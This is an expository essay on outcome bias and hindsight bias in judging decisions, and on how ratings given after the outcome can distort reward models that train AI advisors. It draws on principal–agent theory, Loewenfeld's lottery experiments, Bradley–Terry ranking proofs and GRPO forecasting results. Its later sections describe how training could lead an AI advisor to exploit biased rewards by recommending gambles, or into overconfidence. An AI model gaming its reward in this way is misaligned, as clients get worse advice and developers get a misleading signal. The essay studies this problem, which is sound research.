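Here u′ is the value of one more dollar to the employee. It falls as pay rises, so the left side is larger when pay is higher. The number *a* sets the basic level of pay, and the positive number *b* sets how strongly pay must respond to results to make high effort worthwhile. The terms f_L(x) and f_H(x) are the probabilities of result x under low and high effort.

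For the careless and careful advisors in the example, the bracket equals 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375 after a success and 1 − 0.5/0.2 = −1.5 after a failure. A success therefore raises the right side, and a failure lowers it by four times as much. If a result is equally likely under both levels of effort, the bracket is zero and the employee gets basic pay.

The same reasoning leads to Holmström's **informativeness principle**, under which a further piece of information should affect pay if, and only if, it reveals something about what the employee did that the employer couldn't already infer. Holmström illustrates it with burglary insurance. Suppose that good locks make a break-in less likely but have no effect on how much the burglars take. The customer should then pay a fixed amount toward any burglary, as a reason to fit good locks. The amount shouldn't rise with the size of the loss, which gives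 no evidence about the locks beyond the break-in itself.

Information about luck can matter too, because it changes what a result reveals. In an example from the 1979 paper, a repairman whose machine breaks down should receive more if the fault was in a part he couldn't control. Holmström also proved that even a very noisy signal of effort is worth using if it is free to collect and given the right weight. So noise is a reason to give a result little weight, but not to discard it. If the employer can observe effort directly and doesn't mind bearing risk, pay shouldn't depend on the result at all.

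The online essay *Don't punish yourself for bad luck* points out an odd consequence of the model. The best contract makes hard work worthwhile, so the employer knows that the employee will work hard. When the result is poor, the employer can conclude only that the employee was unlucky, but still pays less, because without that threat the employee would have had no reason to work hard.

An employer can therefore think well of a decision and still pay less for it. This doesn't justify the ratings in Baron and Hershey's experiments, because Baron and Hershey asked participants to rate the quality of the thinking and had promised nobody a bonus. A rating used to train an AI system is harder to classify, since it is both a judgment of the advice and the reward for giving it.

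### Can a judge ever know enough?

Outside a laboratory, people judging a decision can rarely be certain that they know everything the decision maker knew. The philosopher Brian Hedden uses this point to defend hindsight in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019). Jurors deciding whether a railway was negligent will read a summary of the evidence, but a long-serving employee will have seen many things that no summary can convey. Because evidence points toward the truth more often than away from it, learning that a train derailed should make the jurors more confident that the railway's evidence had pointed to a derailment.

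Hedden argues that the outcome can be informative even to a judge who has the same evidence as the person being judged, because the judge may be unsure what that evidence supports. He imagines someone analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who has forgotten how to do one step of the calculation. The calculation gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of cancer if the step is done one way, and a 0.1% chance if it is done the other way. If an exposed person then gets the cancer, the first version is almost certainly right.

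Both arguments are sound, but the less doubt a judge has left, the less the outcome should change the rating. Suppose a reader of the bypass case thinks there is a 5% chance that the physician overlooked a warning sign that doubled the risk of death to 16%. The man's death should raise that probability to about 10%, and his survival should lower it slightly. If the reader would rate the decision 1.8 without the oversight and −2 with it, the average ratings after death and after survival should differ by about 0.2 points. In the replication by Aiyer and colleagues, they differed by 1.36. Hedden himself accepts that people can react more strongly than the evidence warrants.

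Kneer and Skoczeń tried another way to tell a bias from a reasonable inference. They showed 84 people both endings of the flood story side by side, with a different farmer in each. About 80% gave the two farmers the same probability of a flood, to within five points out of 100, and a majority blamed them equally. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that people who react to a single ending are making a mistake by their own standards. This test isn't decisive, because someone who sees one flood and one dry year in otherwise identical circumstances has learned the same thing about both farms, and should give both the same probability even if floods are good evidence of risk.

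Judging by results also has a practical defence, since results can be harder to fake than reasons. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to mislead their judges about what they knew. Holmström ran into this problem in his first job, at the Finnish company Ahlstrom, where he collected data from factories for a model that would guide investment. People at the factories wanted to know which numbers to enter so that the model would favour their plans.

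But people can manipulate results as well. At the American bank Wells Fargo, where bonuses depended on sales, managers opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for, and the bank paid $185 million in penalties. In Atlanta, where schools were under pressure to raise test scores, an investigation found cheating at 44 of 56 schools. In both cases, the measured result was only a stand-in for what the organisation wanted, and the people being judged by it could alter it. A surgeon would find it much harder to fake a patient's survival. A client's satisfaction a month after getting advice is somewhere in between, because the advisor can influence it to some extent.

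One commenter on *Don't punish yourself for bad luck* defends judging by results because bad luck and bad judgment are often impossible to tell apart in a single case. The commenter would reward good outcomes and punish bad ones, expecting luck to even out over many cases. A longer record does help. In the example above, a judge who starts at even odds and sees an advisor succeed with eight clients out of ten should be about 87% sure that the advisor is careful. That estimate holds only if the cases are similar and luck doesn't favour one kind of advisor. Another commenter replies that learning from results alone is slow, and that someone who loses a game of chance and skill should ask whether they could have played better with the information they had.

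### A test for when an outcome counts

Courts also have to decide when a bad result is evidence of a bad decision. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, proposes that an outcome is evidence to the extent that it would be more likely under one side's account of the facts than under the other's.

To apply this to a decision, a judge can first ask what they don't know about it that would change their rating. They should then estimate how often the outcome would occur if that unknown fact were true, and how often if it were false. The outcome should change the rating only if the two figures differ, and only as much as the difference and the judge's initial doubt justify.

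Suppose that, before the fall, the supervisor of the nurse who left the bed railing down thought there was a 20% chance that the patient was restless. If restless patients fall on one night in 20 with the railing down, and calm patients on one in 200, the fall should raise that estimate to about 71%. If the supervisor then learns from a reliable record that the patient was calm all evening, the fall is no longer evidence against the nurse. An outcome is often most useful as a reason to look for such a record.

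The judge should also separate whether a decision was good from whether to make it again. If a hospital quotes an 8% risk of death and 8 of its next 20 patients die, physicians should stop trusting the figure. But physicians who relied on it earlier, with no reason to doubt it, didn't choose badly.

Someone who rates an AI system's advice can usually read the whole conversation, but may not know whether the system's factual claims were true or whether it missed a risk that a competent advisor would have mentioned. If a tenant withholds rent on the system's advice and is evicted, the eviction may be good evidence that the system got the law wrong. But if an investor follows its advice to hold a broad mix of shares and the market falls the next month, the loss is almost no evidence against the advice, because markets fall about as often after good advice as after bad.

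## When does luck in the ratings cancel out, and when does it distort what an AI learns?

Developers train an AI advisor on thousands of ratings, so one client's bad luck with sound investment advice may not matter if another client had good luck with the same advice. Whether the two cancel out depends mainly on how raters turn outcomes into ratings.

A simple model of a rating given after the outcome is

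R = (1 − λ)q + λf(y)

Here q is the expected value of the advice, given what the advisor could know, and y is the value of what happened. The function f describes how the rater responds to the outcome. The **outcome weight**, λ (lambda), is the share of the rating that depends on what happened rather than on what could have been expected. It is 0 for a rater who rates only the decision and 1 for a rater who rates only the outcome.

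### When the average rating is right

Suppose first that raters report the value of the outcome, so that f(y) = y. Luck (y − q) averages zero, so the average of y is q. The average rating is therefore (1 − λ)q + λq, which equals q. Raters who consider only the outcome give the same average rating as raters who ignore it.

Any other straight-line response, f(y) = a + by with b above zero, gives an average rating of λa + (1 − λ + λb)q. This still rises with q, so if raters respond to all advice in the same way, better advice gets a higher average rating. Outcome bias then adds noise without changing how advice ranks on average. Errors from hindsight bias can also cancel, if a good result raises raters' estimates of q and a bad one lowers them, always in proportion to the luck. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that don't depend on the outcome, such as the preference for a pointless X-ray that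 Baron and Hershey found.

A reward model learns the average rating if the developer fits it to numerical ratings by least squares, which minimises the squared prediction errors. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this for any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the ratings but is missing from the reward model's input. Luck is hidden context because the conversation doesn't include the outcome. This result doesn't extend to labels that record only which of two answers a rater judged better.

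*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) objects that scoring an AI's decisions by their outcomes "measures the wrong thing", except under strong assumptions about what the decision maker wants and knows. This is a good objection to judging by one outcome, but an average over many cases can measure decision quality, though only relative to the information in the reward model's input. If that input omits medical records that the advisor could read, the average will mix clients who needed different advice.

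### What the noise costs

Suppose that one piece of advice succeeds 70% of the time and another 65%, and that raters report only success or failure. By the usual standards, a test should have a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For each piece of advice, the developer then needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.70 − 0.65)² ≈ 1,370 outcomes

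1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% significance level and 80% power. The middle bracket adds the variances of the two kinds of outcome. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, larger gaps take far fewer outcomes to detect. Telling 70% from 60% takes about 350 outcomes for each.

Lowering the outcome weight, λ, also reduces the number of ratings needed. With f(y) = y, each rating equals q plus λ times the luck, so the number needed is proportional to the square of λ. About 340 ratings for each piece of advice would be enough at λ = 0.5, and about 55 at λ = 0.2. Real numbers would be higher, because raters also misjudge q and disagree for other reasons.

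### Does training average out luck in practice?

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no event and rewarded each forecast according to the outcome. In their first experiment, 10,000 questions were divided among 20 categories, each category had its own hidden probability, and training used only single yes-or-no results. Two common algorithms, PPO and RLOO, produced forecasts that differed from the observed frequencies by less than 0.01 on average. When a language model predicted the results of real gene experiments, the average error was 0.04 or less.

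A third algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), did much worse, with errors of 0.24 and 0.29. In the first experiment, it pushed every forecast to the lowest or highest probability available. GRPO generates several answers to a question and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. In its standard form, it then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

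An example shows why this division causes overconfidence. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the model generates two forecasts, 80% and 90%. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. The 90% forecast earns 0.12 more than the 80% forecast if the event happens and 0.69 less if it doesn't. On average it earns 0.04 less, so the reward favors the accurate forecast. But with two answers in a group, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference. A lead of 0.12 then counts as much as a deficit of 0.69, so training favors the overconfident forecast, which scores higher four times out of five.

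Bereket and Leskovec fixed the problem by removing the division. *AlphaBet* (2026), which describes a system for forecasting real events, omits the division too, and shows that dividing can also flatten or shift forecasts. A developer who first trains a reward model on many ratings is less exposed to these problems, because the reward model can average out the luck before the division.

### Satisfied or not

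The straight-line result fails when raters say only whether they were satisfied. Suppose clients are satisfied if the outcome is worth at least some cut-off, and the average rating is the share of satisfied clients.

| Cut-off | Advice | Expected value | Satisfied clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | A certain 60 | 60 | 0% |
| 70 | A 40% chance of 100, otherwise 0 | 40 | 40% |
| 50 | A certain 60 | 60 | 100% |
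| 50 | A 60% chance of 150, otherwise 0 | 90 | 60% |

Both times, the advice with the lower expected value gets the better rating. When the cut-off is 70, an outcome of 60 is rated the same as 0, so a gamble can't lower the advisor's rating. A gamble can't raise it when the cut-off is 50, because 60 is then rated the same as 150. More data can't correct this, because the average rating itself favors the worse advice, and a reward model trained on a million such ratings would only reproduce the wrong ranking more precisely.

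Raters can prevent the reversal if they also give enough weight to the decision. Suppose the outcome part of the rating, f(y), is 100 for a satisfied client and 0 for a dissatisfied one. With a cut-off of 70, the certain 60 gets an average rating of 60(1 − λ) and the gamble gets 40 at any λ, so the gamble gets the higher average rating only if λ is above one third. With a cut-off of 50, the certain 60 gets a higher average rating than the better gamble only if λ is above about 0.43.

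A cut-off does no harm if every option leads to one of the same two outcomes. If an infection either clears up or doesn't, and patients click thumbs-up when it clears, the share of thumbs-up equals the success rate and ranks the treatments correctly. A cut-off can misrank options when outcomes vary by degree, as with money, pain or years of life.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that Meta trained on a yes-or-no label, whether a user gave a chatbot's message a "Love" reaction. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. In a live test, the chatbot trained hardest on this signal received 28% more of them, but too much of this training also led to repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users reacted straight away, so luck with the outcome played no part. If they instead saved the reaction for outstanding results,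 the cut-off would be very high, and the reward model would give the highest scores to the advice that most often produced such results, however badly it went the rest of the time.

### Curved responses

Ratings on a longer scale keep more information, but they can still mislead if they don't rise linearly with the outcome. Suppose that ratings rise with the square root of the outcome, so that each further gain adds less. The certain 60 then gets an average rating of 7.7 and the 60% chance of 150 gets 7.3, so the advice with the lower expected value is again rated higher. If ratings rise with the square of the outcome instead, large wins count for more, and the 40% chance of 100 averages 4,000 against 3,600 for the certain 60, despite its lower expected value.

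If the curve is smooth and outcomes don't vary too widely,

average of f(y) ≈ f(q) + ½f″(q) × Var(y)

Var(y) is the variance of the outcome, and f″ measures how the response curve bends, negative where the curve flattens and positive where it steepens. Two pieces of advice with the same expected value can therefore get different average ratings because one is riskier, and the difference grows with λ.

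A client who would be ruined by a $50,000 loss has good reason to fear it more than she would welcome an equal gain. Her caution is already included in y, which measures what the outcome is worth to her. Distortion comes from further unevenness in how she turns that worth into a rating, for example if she blames the advisor more for a loss than she credits the advisor for a gain of equal worth to her.

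In practice, the outcome can affect how strongly people respond to the decision itself. In the Tilburg experiment, for example, the amount the agent risked significantly affected investors' payments after a win but not after a loss.

### Too few outcomes

Luck averages out only over repeated cases, and many questions people bring to an advisor are nearly unique. Suppose one piece of advice succeeds 70% of the time and another 65%. With one outcome for each, the worse advice does better in 19.5% of comparisons and worse in 24.5%, and the rest are ties. Even with 100 outcomes for each, the worse advice has the better record about 20% of the time. A reward model can pool similar conversations to get more outcomes, but the clients in them may have needed different advice.

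Training makes the highest-scoring answers more common, and in small samples those are often the luckiest. If 20 pieces of advice each succeed 70% of the time and each is tried ten times, there is a 96% chance that at least one will succeed nine or ten times and so look much better than it is.

AI agents that learn from their own experience can make this mistake without any human rater. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 language models 256 invented tasks, each with a choice of two tools. In a log of at least 180 past runs of each tool, one had worked 80–93% of the time and the other 50–70%. In a scripted run, an agent chose the better tool, but the tool failed by chance. The model wrote a lesson from this failure, and a fresh session of the same model read the lesson and the log before choosing a tool for the next run.

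The models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading such a lesson and 0.4% of the time after an irrelevant note. The effect was about four times as large when the log included no statement that failures were independent, but then the models could reasonably take a recent failure as a sign of a fault. Nakayashiki detected no similar effect after the worse tool had succeeded by luck.

### Advice that nobody followed

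People who reject advice usually don't learn how it would have worked. Researchers call outcome data with such gaps **selective labels**, because an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. As *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains, medicine has long had this problem. If doctors confirm a diagnosis only in patients they select for a definitive test, they can misjudge how accurate their other tests are.

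Suppose an AI system advises 200 people to start a business. Of the 100 who have savings and experience, 80 follow the advice and 60% of those succeed. Of the other 100, 20 follow it and 20% of those succeed. The developer sees 52 successes among 100 followers. If all 200 had followed the advice and each group's success rate had stayed the same, only 40% would have succeeded. The ratings make the advice look better than it would be for the whole group, and a more persuasive system would lead more of the people who are likely to fail to take it.

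Repeated retraining can cause the opposite error. Advice that has bad luck early on gets low ratings, so the system gives it less often and the developer collects fewer outcomes that could correct the estimate. Advice that has good luck early on stays in use, so later outcomes bring its average down to the right level. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the resulting estimates are too low on average, even if the learner tries a disappointing option less often without dropping it.

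This error hurts risky advice most. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) studies a simple algorithm that usually picks the option with the best average so far but sometimes picks at random, less often as time goes on. One option always gives a reward of 0, while the other gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both average 0, yet the probability that the algorithm picks the safe option approaches 100%. The algorithm can even avoid a better risky option for a time.

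In this example, responses to outcomes follow a straight line, so the bias comes entirely from which outcomes the algorithm observes. Haupt and Narayanan remove it by reweighting the data or by adding a bonus for options with few observations. The effect may be weaker in a language model because it keeps producing varied answers, but a developer who trains only on the current system's advice has the same gap in the data.

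### What does a label measure?

A learning algorithm also needs an assumption about what people's labels mean. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two assumptions about why someone would prefer one short segment of behaviour to another. A segment might be a few moves by a delivery van in a computer game.

The usual assumption is that people prefer the segment with the higher *summed reward*, the total value of what happened in it. Luck counts in full. Knox and colleagues propose that people prefer the segment with less *regret*. In this sense, regret is not an emotion. The regret of a choice is the expected value of the best available option minus the expected value of the option chosen. A sound choice has no regret even if it ends badly, and buying an overpriced lottery ticket has positive regret even if the ticket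 wins. Both models use the same logistic curve as the Bradley–Terry model:

- Summed reward: P(A preferred to B) = logistic(reward of A − reward of B)
- Regret: P(A preferred to B) = logistic(regret of B − regret of A)

In the rating formula, a rater with λ = 1 and f(y) = y judges by summed reward. A rater with λ = 0 ranks the options for a single choice in the same order that regret does. A rater with outcome bias falls between these two cases.

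Knox and colleagues use a gamble to show why it matters whether people judge by outcome or by regret. A safe option pays 0, and a risky one has an equal chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the better choice. If the prize is 9, it is worth −0.5, so the safe option is better. Someone who always prefers the better outcome will rank winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, whichever the prize, so their labels can't show whether to take the gamble, however many are collected. Someone who judges by regret will prefer the gamble if the prize is 11 and the safe option if it is 9, whether the gamble wins or loses.

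As with the cut-off, the labels based on outcomes record which result was better but not by how much. If raters make more mistakes when two outcomes are close, their error rate gives some information about the size of the difference, though perhaps very little. If one unit of reward equals one point on the Bradley–Terry scale, raters would wrongly prefer the safe option to a win of 9 about once in 8,100 comparisons, and to a win of 11 about once in 60,000.

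A learner that treated the outcome-based labels as judgments of the choice would make a different error. It would give the gamble the same score as the safe option, even if the prize were 1,000, because the gamble would still win half of their comparisons.

The opposite mistake does less harm, according to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023). If people judge by regret and the learner treats their labels as reward, it learns to score the best action zero and other actions below zero, by how much worse they are. Maximising these scores leads to the same best behaviour if the learner estimates them accurately. If it wrongly scores some actions above zero, an agent may go round in circles to collect reward.

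It is less clear whether people judge by regret when luck is involved. In the 2022 study, 50 people gave 1,812 preferences between segments of the delivery game. The regret model predicted these preferences best, with an average error of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for random guessing. This shows that people consider where the van ends up as well as what it has earned so far, but it doesn't show that they ignore luck, because nothing in the game depended on chance.

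Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, added tunnels that moved the van to a random place. They also separated regret from the *change in expected return*, which is what the van gained during the segment plus the change in its prospects. The two measures agree when nothing is random, but a lucky trip through a tunnel improves the change in expected return without changing regret. Asking people which path reflected better decision-making, instead of which path they preferred, moved their answers only slightly towards the regret model. The shift was not statistically significant, but with ten people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect.

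Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the differences between these models mostly disappear in current language-model training, which usually concerns single answers. That is reasonable when raters judge an answer right after reading it, because luck in the outcome can't affect the rating, but the differences return when raters wait for the outcome.

Ratings also depend on what raters expect to happen next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is best for a perfect driver but dangerous for a poor one. In their human study, changing what people believed about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. Likewise, the best plan for someone who carries it out perfectly may be bad for the actual client.

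*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) proposes a model between summed reward and regret. The rater adds the rewards that occurred in a segment to a rough estimate of what will follow if the system continues as it is. The rating therefore includes luck only up to the end of the segment. A client who rates retirement advice after a month is in a similar position, because the month's gain or loss has already happened while the next 20 years are still a forecast.

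## When do ratings given after the outcome reward gambling?

When clients report only whether they were satisfied, and any result above a fixed cut-off satisfies them, a gamble can look better than a safer option with a higher expected value. Some clients instead compare their result with what they would have got from the option they turned down. That comparison can also reward bad advice, even when the client knows everything the advisor knew.

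Loewenfeld (2024), in *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making*, gives the example of a politician deciding whether to build a dike. Suppose the dike costs $10 million and would prevent $200 million of damage if a flood came, and there is a 10% chance of a flood before the next election. The dike would prevent $20 million of damage on average, so it is worth building. But nine times out of ten no flood comes, and the money looks wasted. If voters judge only by results, a politician who doesn't build the dike has a 90% chance of re-election.

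### A better option that usually loses

Loewenfeld's experiment uses pairs of lotteries with the same property. In the first pair, lotteries G and B both depend on a single spin of a wheel of fortune with three equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G pays | €19.98 | €10.76 | €1.54 | €10.76 |
| B pays | €1.09 | €19.53 | €10.31 | €10.31 |
| G minus B | +€18.89 | −€8.77 | −€8.77 | +€0.45 |

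G is the better choice whatever a person's attitude to risk. Each lottery has a high, a middle and a low prize with equal chances, and each of G's prizes is 45 cents higher than the matching prize in B. But B pays more in two states out of three, because it pays its high prize when G pays its middle one, and its middle prize when G pays its low one.

In Loewenfeld's model, a person judging the choice knows the odds but gives extra weight to the state that occurred. The judge raises that state's probability from q to q + λ(1 − q) and multiplies the other probabilities by 1 − λ, where λ is the outcome weight. With λ = 0.1, the state that occurred counts for 40% instead of 33%, and the other two count for 30% each. If the wheel stops at state 3, the judge values G at €9.84 and B at €10.31, and so approves of an agent who chose B.

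This is the same as approving of G only when

λ × (G's payoff − B's payoff) + (1 − λ) × (G's expected value − B's expected value) > 0

In states 2 and 3 the left side is −8.77λ + 0.45(1 − λ), which is negative when λ is above 0.45/9.22, or about 0.05. A judge who bases as little as 6% of the comparison on the outcome will therefore approve of B twice as often as G.

If the same judge reported how much better one lottery seemed than the other, the ratings would favour G. With λ = 0.1, the left side is +2.29 in state 1 and −0.47 in each of the other states. The average is 0.45, and it is the same at every λ because the response is linear. The ratings go wrong when the judge gives only a yes-or-no answer, because that counts G's win by €18.89 as no more than a win by €8.77.

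B is no riskier than G, since its prizes are equally spread out. A yes-or-no comparison rewards an option for winning often, regardless of how much it wins or loses. If the alternative is a certain 60, a 90% chance of 65 and otherwise nothing is worth less on average (58.5) but wins nine comparisons out of ten. A 10% chance of 1,000 is worth more on average (100) but loses nine out of ten. Such ratings therefore encourage people to skip the dike and discourage long shots that are worth taking. Loewenfeld suggests this could help explain why financial managers often take risks that usually pay a little and occasionally lose a lot, and why companies hesitate to fund ambitious research.

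Loewenfeld proves that the problem extends beyond these numbers. For any lottery with at least three different payoffs and no state with a probability of one half or more, there is another lottery that is worse whatever one's attitude to risk, but that a sufficiently outcome-biased judge will approve of more often.

### Which choices people rewarded

In 2023, Loewenfeld ran the experiment with 282 people, most of them students, at the Toulouse School of Economics. Half were agents, who chose between lotteries for someone else. The other half were principals, who received whatever the chosen lottery paid and decided whether the agent got a €10 bonus. If a principal refused, the bonus went to another agent picked at random, so refusing saved the principal no money.

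Seventy-three principals decided on the bonus separately for every choice the agent could make and every state the wheel could reach, with the payoffs of both lotteries on the screen. The other 68 decided knowing only which lottery the agent had chosen. At the end, all the principals chose between the same lotteries for themselves and picked the better one 94% of the time.

Principals who didn't know the result gave the bonus for about 86% of choices of the better lottery and 34% of choices of the worse one. When principals knew the result, it strongly affected whether they gave the bonus. In the first pair of lotteries, 90% of them rewarded an agent for choosing G in state 1, but only 24% did so in state 3. For B, the share ranged from 17% in state 1 to 83% in state 2. Among principals who knew the result, an agent who chose the lottery the principal preferred raised the chance of a bonus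 by only 5 percentage points, compared with 38 points among those who didn't know it.

Four pairs of lotteries differed in how much better G was than B. For each pair, Loewenfeld also used a second arrangement that kept the same prizes but moved B's to different states, so that G usually gave the larger prize. The table shows how many percentage points more likely an agent was to get the bonus for choosing G than for choosing B.

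| Pair | G's average advantage | Result unknown, G usually loses | Result known, G usually loses | Result known, G usually wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0.45 | +28 | −6 | +14 |
| 2 | €1.10 | +43 | +11 | +19 |
| 3 | €3.59 | +63 | +22 | +37 |
| 4 | €5.23 | +63 | +31 | +34 |

In the first pair, agents had a better chance of the bonus if they chose the worse lottery. Of the 73 principals who knew the result, 22 favoured B with their bonuses and then chose G for themselves, compared with 6 of the 68 who didn't know it. Knowing the result weakened the incentive to choose well in the other three pairs, but reversed it only in the first, where choosing badly cost the principal about 4% of the average payoff.

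Loewenfeld also estimated λ from the decisions of 62 principals whose answers were consistent enough. A single estimate for the whole group was 0.59, but few individuals were near it. About 42% had a λ above 0.9 and 18% had one below 0.1, so many principals rewarded almost only results or almost only choices. λ was lower among principals who took longer to decide and among those who scored higher on a cognitive reflection test, which uses questions with an obvious but wrong answer. Loewenfeld takes this as a sign that rewarding results is a mistake rather than a considered preference.

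If everyone had followed the rule exactly with a λ of 0.59, B would have earned the bonus twice as often as G. The actual gap was much smaller, partly because some principals ignored results and partly because people make errors, though fewer when a difference is large. Raters who reliably pick the better result can produce more misleading labels than careless ones. Suppose raters look only at the results and make errors as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. They prefer G in 33% of comparisons if a difference of €1 counts as one point on the model's scale, and in 49% if it takes €10 to make one point.

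The principals could compare the payoffs unusually easily because they saw both, whereas most clients never see the outcome of the option not chosen. Hindsight simulation could put raters in the same position if it showed them the simulated consequences of two answers under the same chance events.

### How agents responded

An agent who cared only about the bonus should have chosen B in the first pair if the principal was going to know the result. Loewenfeld asked agents how likely they thought a bonus was in each case and paid them for accuracy. Among agents whose principals would know the result, 58% expected B to give them the better chance of a bonus in the first pair. In the second pair, 53% still expected this, although G actually gave them the better chance by 11 percentage points. If anything, agents overestimated how much principals would reward results.

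Most of them chose G anyway. In the first pair, they chose it 71% of the time, compared with 75% among agents whose principals wouldn't know the result, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second pair, the figures were 69% and 82%, a significant difference. The other two pairs had no significant drop.

Some agents may have felt obliged to choose well for their principal. Loewenfeld thinks many hadn't thought about the bonus. Agents made their first choices in about 15 seconds, whether or not their principal would know the result. They later needed 55 seconds to enter their expectations for one pair, and then chose again. In the first two pairs, agents who expected B to pay them better chose G 100% of the time at the lowest score on the reflection test, falling to 29% at the highest. These percentages are rough because each score covers at most 15 choices. Economics students were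 also about 30 percentage points more likely than others to choose B when they expected it to pay them better.

The laboratory agents never learned whether a choice had earned them a bonus, so they could not learn by trial and error. *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting* (Loewenfeld, 2025) proposes a larger online experiment in which agents could. In one version, each agent keeps the same principal, makes 15 choices for each of four lottery tasks, and learns after every choice whether the bonus was paid. The principals also see a summary of the incentives they have created for one of the lottery pairs and may revise their decisions.

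In the online experiments, principals' rewards again gave agents an incentive to choose the worse lottery, both in single encounters and when principals could influence an agent's later choices. Telling principals about these incentives and letting them revise their decisions did not eliminate the incentives. Overall, the online agents responded to them, mainly because of those who scored high on cognitive reflection. The Toulouse agents' restraint is therefore weak evidence that advisors in general would ignore such rewards.

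### When a reward model counts wins

A developer who asks raters which of two answers turned out better collects the same kind of label as the principals' bonuses, and luck is again hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on comparisons with hidden context ranks answers by **Borda count**, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often it beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally likely to come up. The paper's examples include disagreements between raters and mixed instructions, but not luck in outcomes.

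If raters compare G with B in the same state and always prefer the better result, B wins two out of three comparisons. The reward model then scores B about 0.7 points higher than G, because in the Bradley–Terry model that difference corresponds to a two-in-three chance of winning. Since the language model is trained to produce high-scoring answers, it will recommend B.

If the two outcomes instead come from different clients with independent luck, G wins six of the nine equally likely combinations, and the reward model ranks the lotteries correctly. But it can still rank other gambles too high. A 60% chance of 65, and otherwise nothing, is worth 39 on average but beats a certain 60 in 60% of comparisons.

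Counting wins can mislead even when most raters get every comparison right. Suppose a reward model learns from comparisons among three pieces of advice, with each pair compared equally often.

| Advice | Expected value | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| A certain 60 | 60 | 80% |
| A certain 50 | 50 | 30% |
| A 40% chance of 100, otherwise 0 | 40 | 40% |

In each pair, the advice with the higher expected value wins most of the time. Yet the reward model scores the gamble above the certain 50, even though the certain 50 wins 60% of their direct comparisons. This happens because the certain 50 always loses to the certain 60, while the gamble beats the certain 60 whenever it pays off. If the language model later faces a choice between only the certain 50 and the gamble, training will push it toward the gamble. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist, and that no method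 can always recover the ranking by expected value from comparisons alone, however many it has.

They identify one situation in which comparisons do give the right ranking. The hidden influences must be independent from one answer to the next and must vary in the same way for all of them. For advice, this roughly means that every recommendation is equally risky. That might be true of two similar share funds, but not of a savings account and a new business.

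Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose **distributional preference learning**, in which the reward model estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single one. A wide range is a sign that something hidden is affecting the labels. They tested the method on data that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels without marking which was which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to elicit one. When answers were scored by the bottom end of their range, this fell to 13%, and accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Scoring advice this way would penalize gambles, but also risks that are worth taking.

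None of these experiments trained an AI advisor, so they don't show whether training would produce one that exploits an incentive most of the Toulouse agents ignored. There is good reason to expect that it would, because the agents had to think about what their principals would reward, while an optimisation algorithm only has to make high-scoring answers more common. Detecting a gap of 6 percentage points by the usual statistical standards takes roughly 1,100 ratings of each option, which is a small number for a popular product.

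The forecasting experiments by Bereket and Leskovec support this inference. GRPO's division step, which is equivalent to counting wins when forecasts are scored in pairs, made models badly overconfident, though nobody had told them that overconfidence would increase their reward. However, real advice is more varied than two lotteries, and a reward model can favour advice like B only if it can recognise such advice from the conversation. It might well learn that "you don't need the insurance" usually turns out better, but many bad gambles don't share a common wording like this.

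### Learning only from successes

Some training methods skip the comparison and imitate the cases that went best. For example, a developer might keep the conversations whose clients reported the best results and train the next version on those. This works when results depend mainly on the advice, but when luck matters, the best results can come mostly from gambles.

Suppose half of all advice leads to a guaranteed result of 60, and the other half to a gamble with a 10% chance of 100 and a 90% chance of 0. The gamble averages only 10, but it produces every result of 100, and those make up 5% of all cases. If a developer trains a new system on only the best 5% of cases, every example will be a gamble and the system will learn to always gamble. The average result will then fall from 35 to 10.

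A less selective developer would do better. If the developer keeps the best 20% of cases, a quarter of them are successful gambles and the rest are certain 60s. Training on them cuts the share of gambles from 50% to 25%, and repeating the process cuts it to 12.5%. If the developer keeps only the best 8%, the share rises to 62.5% in the first round and reaches 100% by the fourth. The threshold is 10%, the gamble's chance of success, because when the developer keeps a smaller fraction than that, a gamble is more likely than the average case to be kept.

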